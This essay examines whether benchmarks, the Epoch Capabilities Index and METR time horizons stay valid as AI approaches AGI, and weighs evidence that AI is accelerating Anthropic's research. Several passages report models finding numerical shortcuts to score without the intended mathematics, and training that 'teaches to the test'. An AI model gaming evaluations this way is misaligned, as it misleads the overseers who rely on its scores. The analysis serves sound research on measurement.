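# Will today's measures of AI capability still work as systems approach AGI?

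## What is a measurement framework for AI, and how could it fail as systems grow?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most public statements about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do are based on benchmarks. Developers report scores when they release a model, and researchers plot those scores over time to track the field's progress. A score on its own is only a count of right answers. Supporting a statement such as "this model reasons better than last year's" requires a measurement framework, which is a set of tests together with the axes, units and statistical model used to draw conclusions about a system from its results.

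Researchers designed today's measurement frameworks around the language models of the last few years. Several developers are now aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and the same frameworks may not give meaningful results for such systems. Similarly, a mercury thermometer works at everyday temperatures but can't track the air temperature below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes.

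### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurement, evaluation and claim, three steps that people often treat as one. Suppose a system answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The measurement is 75% accuracy. An evaluation interprets that number in context, for example as proficiency in competition-level algebra. A claim is what someone then asserts or decides based on it, perhaps that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

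Some claims concern a criterion, something we can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook. Others concern a construct, such as "mathematical reasoning" or general capability, which statisticians treat as a latent variable and infer from a pattern of test results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into an estimate of general capability.

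Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. The 75% score on olympiad problems gives fair support to the claim about textbook algebra, since the problems draw on related techniques. It gives weak support to the claim about expert reasoning, which also involves common sense and adaptability. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. Validity can also matter legally. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk.

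A test can also stop being valid over time. We infer that a test-taker who solves olympiad problems can also do textbook algebra because the two abilities have gone together in the test-takers studied so far. A new kind of test-taker might have one without the other.

### Axes, units and scales

An axis is a dimension for comparing systems, such as general capability or reasoning, and a unit is a fixed step along it. The type of scale determines which arithmetic on an axis's numbers is meaningful. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies his classification to AI. The lowest type, the nominal scale, only sorts things into named groups, such as models grouped by architecture. The other three types also put things in order.

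| Scale | Everyday example | AI example | Changes that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Rank on a leaderboard | Any change that preserves the order |
| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | A capability score from item response theory | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Weight in kilograms | Training time or energy use | Multiplying by a positive constant |

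Finishing places in a race do not show whether the winner led by a metre or a lap. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is a convention. Weight has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10. Item response theory, in the second row, is a statistical model that places test-takers and test items on one scale, based on which items each test-taker gets right or wrong. Perrier rightly calls the interval-scaled capability score "hypothetical", since its steps are equal only if the model's assumptions hold.

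The type of scale determines which claims about AI a measurement can support. "Model A is better than model B" requires only an ordinal scale, but "Progress sped up this year" requires an interval scale because it compares two differences. A benchmark percentage can usually support at most the first claim. It has a true zero as a count of right answers, but as a measure of ability it is usually ordinal at best. A score of zero does not show that a model knows no mathematics, and 40% does not show twice the ability of 20%.

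### What changes when systems grow

An AI system's capabilities depend on its substrate, which includes the hardware, model architecture, training method and amount of computation. Growth can mean training a similar model on more data with more computation. It can also mean a change in kind, such as a new training method, many agents working together on one task, or a system whose abilities exceed any person's.

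Growth of the first kind mostly pushes systems towards or past the end of a scale. A change in kind is a harder problem because it may alter the relation between the test and the ability. It can also leave a test without an answer key, because if the abilities tested are beyond any person's, graders would have to judge answers that nobody knew beforehand.

### Four ways to fail

Saturation is the easiest failure to see. A test saturates when scores come so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. This can happen quickly, as it did with the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch added this level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, each of which condenses a research project of several weeks into a question that a computer can grade. According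 to QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Fourteen months later, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, reported a score of 97.6%. The model also solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

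The two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes 50 problems, 48 of them private, so a score of 5% meant two or three right answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. A score of 97.6% matches 40 right answers out of 41. Scores clearly rose from near the bottom to near the top, but the exact number of points gained means little because the test changed. Even a far stronger successor could get only one more of the private problems right.

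The room left for improvement on one test tells us little about the room left in the subject. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that remained open in August 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Four other models solved none, including Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI lists at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The Erdős test therefore cannot yet distinguish between those four models. The difference in scores between the two tests may not reflect mathematical difficulty alone, because the Erdős test also requires a model to write its proof in the formal language Lean, within a budget of $300 per problem.

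The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test from 2020, around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise. Greg Burnham goes further in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) and calls benchmarks obsolete if they consist of text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can do in several hours.

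A test can fail well before models reach its maximum score if a ten-point gain stops representing the same amount of progress. If 60 of a test's 100 questions depend on a single technique, a model that learns it might go from 20% to 80%, while the next ten points might take several unrelated advances. Lizka (2026) describes the same problem in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, using the 300 problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers. A 20-point gain there means 60 more problems solved. A new training method might have sped up progress in mathematics, or the 60 problems might have been similar and all required one skill that earlier models lacked. The only way to tell is to examine the problems themselves. Lizka has more trust in measures with natural units, such as the human working time used to define a time horizon.

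The stretching gets worse as systems grow, for a reason Lizka touches on in a footnote. When existing tests cannot tell similar models apart, people have an incentive to make tests that can, so tasks cluster around the abilities of current models. The scale then has many tasks near the level of current systems and very few near the level a much stronger system would reach.

Axes can also split or merge. A single number for general capability works as long as models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Barry and Jaeho Lee computed the same kind of index for each subject separately in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026). Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored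 167, so which model is better depends on the axis. The split is only a few points, and it can close again. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found in May 2026 that earlier Claude models did much worse in mathematics than their general scores would suggest, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of the expected level. If that gap vanished for a family of models, the mathematics axis would add no information to the general one for that family.

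The last failure occurs when systems find ways to score well without using the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. FrontierMath grades only the final answer and lets the model run code, so a model could find the right number without doing the mathematics the question was meant to require. QbitAI reported that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said earlier AI attempts looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution came quite close to his own. Two models could thus earn the same point by very different methods. Developers can unintentionally make the problem worse. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if a laboratory guides its training with a benchmark that captures the desired ability poorly, further training may amount to "teaching to the test".

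This kind of gap may already exist between index scores and paid work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but in this case a top index score did not mean that a model could do the job.

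### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier thinks these problems arise because evaluators rarely state what kind of quantity they are measuring. Perrier's proposal draws on the representational theory of measurement, which mathematicians and psychologists developed in the twentieth century. The theory starts with a set of AI systems and a relation among them, such as "is at least as capable as". To measure the systems is to find a function φ that assigns each one a number and preserves the relation, so that φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as capable as b. Perrier wants evaluators to declare four things with every measurement: the systems and relations they are studying, the number system they map them onto, the mapping itself, and the transformations that would leave its meaning unchanged. These transformations determine the scale type, so a benchmark's designers would have to state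 whether a ten-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

Such a function exists only if the relation is transitive (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C) and complete, meaning that any two systems can be compared. AI systems are often not comparable in this way. Lizka describes two Gemini 3 models from Google, one of which solved about 40% of FrontierMath's first three tiers and 20% of Tier 4, while the other solved about 60% and 5%, so neither is at least as good as the other on both sets of problems. Perrier accepts that capability may not fit on a single scale, in which case one needs several scales or only a partial order.

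The proposal also divides an AI system into five layers. From bottom to top, they are the physical hardware, the system software, the model with its weights, the behaviour on tasks, and phenomena that emerge in context, such as cooperation among agents. Instruments can measure the lowest layer directly in standard units such as the kilowatt-hour, which are the same for any chip. Capability belongs to the upper layers, where researchers have to infer it from behaviour. The units most likely to remain valid when the hardware changes are therefore the least informative about capability.

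Perrier accordingly asks for invariance, meaning that a measure should keep its meaning as systems change. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has a precise version of the idea. Let X be a test result, θ the latent ability and g the population that a test-taker comes from. The test has measurement invariance if, for every value of θ and every population g,

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ).

The condition means that once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing which population they belong to adds nothing to our prediction of their result. An arithmetic test full of long English sentences violates it for pupils who are still learning English, because they will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic. FrontierMath would violate it if two generations of models had an equal grasp of the mathematics but one was much better at finding answers by numerical experiment.

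Where invariance fails, Perrier suggests, researchers may need different categories at different scales, much as physicists measure different phenomena at the quantum and human scales. That is a reasonable fallback, but it would mean giving up a single measure that covers everything from today's models to AGI. The paper outlines a research programme with definitions and sketches. It does not construct a measurement scale or test any models, so it leaves open whether any capability measure now in use meets the invariance condition.

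### Distance to AGI

Measuring progress toward AGI requires a definition of AGI, and people do not agree on one. Some definitions start from the abilities that psychologists measure in people, some from the share of paid work a system could do, and others from how well it handles problems it has never met. Each calls for a different measure, and a system's results can vary widely between them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system finds its way in unfamiliar environments, although OpenAI ran it with two changed settings. The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. A reader who defines AGI by the first kind of test might conclude that AGI is close, while one who defines it by the second would see that most of the test is still unsolved.

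Neither percentage measures what fraction of the way to AGI has been covered. Measuring that would require an interval scale and agreed start and end points, and grab-bag benchmarks have none of these. Lizka advises dropping such fractions and tracking particular milestones instead. Lizka also recommends that people who do want to measure progress towards AGI first describe the path they expect, even if only as a rough series of stages, so that others can see which dimension they mean.

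## Can one index compare today's models with far stronger ones?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to build something like an interval scale from assorted benchmarks. Any single benchmark soon saturates, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty to score about 200 models on one scale.

### How the index works

The formula comes from item response theory. Epoch assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models pass its difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

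score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units stronger should score 88%, and one four units stronger 98%. Psychologists usually apply the formula to single questions, but Epoch applies it to whole benchmarks, so the fit uses only a model's overall percentage, not which questions it got right.

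Inverting the formula turns a score p into a distance: a(C − D) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Statisticians call the right-hand side the logit of p.

Overlapping benchmarks can then connect models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 82% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 1.5 units above the old one. It scores only 18% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1.5 units above the newer model's capability. The newest model scores 62% on the hard benchmark, half a unit above its difficulty. Adding the steps puts the newest model 3.5 units above the old one, though they share no test. Without a model in between whose scores on both benchmarks are not close to 0% or 100%, that distance could be almost anything.

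Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Its *Methodology* treats each score as a random draw from a distribution around the curve, so each model's capability estimate comes with an uncertainty interval.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Epoch sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the estimated distance between those two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale arbitrary and says it has no maximum.

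*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Growth at that rate from GPT-5's score would have brought the record to about 168 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 reached 174 roughly five months ahead of the trend.

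### Strain at the top

Fable 5.2 lies 24 points above GPT-5, more than the gap between the two anchor models. Small errors can matter a great deal at this level, because the logit changes faster near the ends of a benchmark's range. A rise from 50% to 51% increases the logit by 0.04, while a rise from 97% to 98% increases it by 0.42, about ten times as much.

Suppose a model's index score is based on a single benchmark with 100 questions and a slope of 0.1 per index point. One more right answer adds 0.4 index points for a model in the middle of the benchmark's range. For a model at 97%, it adds 4.2 points, as much as the best index score rises in three and a half months. If the answer key is wrong on three questions, a model that knows every correct answer scores 97%. Correcting one of those errors in the key then raises its index score by 4.2 points, even though the model hasn't changed.

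Epoch's method reduces this problem. It assumes that scores near the ends of the range vary less than scores in the middle, and it accounts for how flat the curve is there. The formula in Epoch's methodology implies that a benchmark gets only about 12% as much weight in the estimate for a model that scores 97% on it as in the estimate for one that scores 50%. Each model's estimate therefore depends mostly on benchmarks where it scores near the middle of the range. This helps only while such benchmarks exist, and there are few of them for the strongest models.

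The plain logistic curve also assumes that the best attainable score is 100%. On MMLU it is about 93%, and the curve treats the missing 7% as a weakness of the AI model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this in a separate index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code, by rescaling each result to allow for lucky guesses and the best attainable score. This requires knowing the best attainable score, which is hardest to find out on the most difficult tests.

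The size of a model's lead near the top of every test would also depend heavily on the choice of curve, which is a convention. Psychometricians have long used the cumulative normal curve as an alternative to the logistic one. With suitable scaling, the two differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, so it would be hard to tell from real benchmark scores which fits better. But a rise from 98% to 99.9% counts for 3.0 units on the logistic curve and only 1.8 on the scaled normal curve.

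A system with full marks on every benchmark would have no definite score. Its results would set a lower limit on its capability but no upper limit, and Epoch's starting assumptions about capability are deliberately wide and flat, so they would do little to narrow the range. Two such systems would look the same even if one was far stronger. Harder benchmarks would separate them, but placing those benchmarks on the existing scale would again require models with middling scores on both the old and new tests. If capability jumped far enough between generations, there might be no such models.

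Some loss of precision is already visible. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, whose score is close to an anchor, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026 and scored 162.5. At the current trend, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. Scores also shift when Epoch refits the index. The score of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, rose from 91.4 in a dataset that ended in December 2025 to 96.0 in a later one, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 166 in September 2026 to 169 in November.

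### The indexes at Anthropic and METR

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own version of the index, called AECI. The technical note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces it to Anthropic's safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. AECI uses the same statistical method but puts Anthropic's internal benchmarks and public ones on a common scale. It can therefore include models that Anthropic has not released. But outsiders cannot examine the internal tests, and equal scores on AECI and Epoch's index do not mean the same thing.

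METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, has developed METR's Capability Index (MCI). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix on how METR models it. METR is better known for its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Indexes that use the same benchmarks will tend to share the same distortions, so the more these indexes' tests overlap, the less well they can check one another.

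### Are the points equal steps?

An index can rank every model correctly and still give a false picture of the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over roughly 2024 and 2025 as over the two years before, and estimated that the 90% acceleration came in April 2024. Epoch says in its FAQ that the slope has no meaning by itself, but that a change in the slope shows progress speeding up or slowing down. A change in the slope shows this only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at 125 as at 150.

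Imagine three models, released a year apart, with scores of 130, 140 and 160. The table shows them on three scales. The last row assumes that 130 points corresponds to one hour of human work and that the hours double every 5 points. This is roughly the relationship Epoch AI found between the index and METR's time horizons when the index launched.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Second year's gain compared with the first |
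|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 130 | 140 | 160 | 2 times |
| Base-2 logarithm of the points above 120 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | Equal |
| Hours of human work | 1 | 4 | 64 | 20 times |

Every row puts the models in the same order, but the pace of progress doubles in the first row, stays steady in the second and increases enormously in the third. If benchmark results can only establish the models' order, all three descriptions are equally good.

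The logistic formula gives definite distances between models only because Epoch assumes that all benchmarks follow one curve, which can be shifted or stretched but not bent. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, of any shape, we could stretch one part of the capability scale, squeeze another and redraw the curves to match without changing any predicted score. Only the order of the models would then be certain. Under Epoch's assumption, a rise from 20% to 30% represents about the same gain in capability as a rise from 80% to 87% on the same benchmark. It is hard to see why tests written by different people, each with its own mixture of easy and hard questions, would all follow the same curve.

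Even if they did, the equal steps would be in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not be what we care about. A learner driver who doubles the odds of passing the driving test each month is not necessarily getting better at driving at a constant rate.

The choice of new benchmarks could also distort the trend, since researchers tailor tests to current models. Suppose capability grew steadily, but the tests added after 2024 mostly covered mathematics and coding and favoured reasoning models. The general axis would shift towards what those models did best, and steady growth would look like an acceleration. Conversely, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that ECI scores may be biased towards straight lines because benchmark writers react to models and developers react to benchmarks. Such a bias could hide a real acceleration.

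These objections have good replies. The form of the curve may be a convention, but Epoch uses the same one for every model and benchmark, so nobody can stretch the scale differently to suit each new result. Epoch has also compared the index with other measures and tested whether its trends predict later models.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* did both, using the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the WeirdML index. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked which best predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for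 reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon because this puts progress on a roughly straight line. On the original scale in hours, the curve would have bent upwards even without a break. All three measures also draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Epoch points out that the speed-up may be smaller on work that is harder to check.

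Successful prediction is the better argument. If straight lines on the ECI predict the scores of models nobody has built yet, the index is useful whatever its points mean. But a stretched version of the index, with the trend line stretched to match, would make the same predictions. Successful predictions would therefore show that progress has been regular, but not which spacing of the points is right. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not give a precise rate of growth. I think the evidence that something changed in mathematics and programming around the arrival of reasoning models is much better than the evidence for any particular multiple.

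Translating index points into anything outside the benchmarks is harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation and some from the messiness of real work, but anyone who infers a gain in usefulness from a gain in points has to explain the gap.

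### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

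Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its staff. They also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Readers cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

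It matters whether the data show a steeper slope or a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. However, dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

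Such estimates are sensitive to the choice of the last model, as Epoch's public scores show. The scores of Anthropic's models rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. They then rose to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. If we stop at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the second rate falls to 16 points a year and the speed-up to 1.3 times.

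In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questioned the cause of the speed-up. On this reading, the best ECI score began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI, which then had the leading models, sped up. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. So each company sped up once, and the field as a whole did not double its pace twice. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

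This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's, but it leads to a different forecast, because a one-off gain from a new training method may not recur, while AI that speeds up AI research could bring further acceleration. The redacted evidence may support METR's explanation, but the shape of the index curve is not enough to tell which is right.

We can compare how fast the two companies improved even if a point on the index represents different gains in capability at different parts of the scale. OpenAI went from 147.1 with o3 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in just over twelve months. Anthropic covered that whole range and slightly more, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, in a little over eight months. Stretching or squeezing the scale would affect both companies equally, so Anthropic would still be faster, subject to the error in the scores. This reasoning can't show whether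 one company is accelerating, because its earlier and later models cover different parts of the scale.

Anthropic's safety policy nevertheless depends on a ratio of that kind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of that research, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

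People with access to similar evidence have disagreed about whether AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it already has.

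The difference between 1.9 and 2 is tiny compared with the effect of choosing a different break date, let alone a different spacing of the scale. A modest error in the ratio would also become a large error in the estimate of how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress through better software alone would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computation for experiments matter about equally, researchers' labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times.

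A threshold could avoid some of this by using computation as its unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. If that pace doubled, they would need about 36 times less each year. These ratios are meaningful because computation has a true zero and equal units, and judging whether two models are equally capable only requires ranking them. Measuring the pace would still require benchmarks that can show when models are equally capable, along with training computation figures that companies often keep private.

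## Does human working time stay usable as a unit of difficulty?

METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expresses AI capability in hours of human work. Hours are familiar to everyone, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have no meaning outside the index. Hours also have a true zero, equal steps and no maximum, so they seem to avoid the problems with percentages and index points. But METR uses hours to measure difficulty, which works only as long as tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

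### How METR computes a horizon

METR first pays people to attempt each task and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, mostly software work such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result. Typically about four engineers attempt a task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable measurements, for instance because too few people succeeded.

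AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch uses, to the results:

P(success) = σ(α − β log₂ t).

Here t is the human time, α reflects the model's strength, and β determines how quickly success falls off each time t doubles. The curve crosses 50% where α = β log₂ t, so the time horizon is

h = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. One hour is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours, so it lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The curve crosses 50% there, so the model's horizon is one hour. Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, from 4 to 1 at 15 minutes to 1 to 4 at four hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model is 15 minutes.

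A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a model with a one-hour horizon have a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Human time therefore leaves much of the difficulty unexplained, even close to the horizon.

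Task length also depends on who is being timed. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and expects people who do equivalent work every day to be faster. A bug that takes a newcomer two hours might take the programmer who wrote the code ten minutes. Anyone who takes a two-hour horizon to mean two hours of their own work will therefore overestimate what the AI can do.

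### Running out of long tasks

The original analysis used 170 tasks and found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Most of the tasks behind those estimates took people eight hours or less, which left little room to measure much longer horizons.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For the same models, the measured doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because a different set of tasks measures a slightly different quantity.

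By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, even with its extra tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra took the new estimate as a sign that this prediction was much too conservative, but did not take the 12 hours literally, because there were few very long tasks and their human times were more often guesses.

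In May, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. With so few tasks, a single result can change the estimate a great deal. Solving three of the five instead of two raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. If those five tasks were the only evidence, and each doubling of task length halved the odds of success, that one result would more than double the estimated horizon. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

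Analysis choices also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

METR's update of November 2026 added harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or growth of about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, had also found tenfold annual growth, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The November figure does not show whether that slowdown has begun. The doubling time is longer than January's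 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks again, and the previous change alone had moved the figure by 20 days.

### Work without a finishing line

A program can score the tasks behind these horizons. METR also tried tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's rating of evaluation design did improve within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Presumably an evaluation can pass that bar without being useful to METR.

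It is hard to see how hours could measure difficulty on such tasks. Two people could each spend a day designing an evaluation, one producing something valuable and the other something worthless. Human time measures difficulty only when a task has a fixed standard and we can tell when someone has met it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI has reported that its models also do less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes. (The smaller ratio of 33 in the previous section comes from matching the same models on both sides.)

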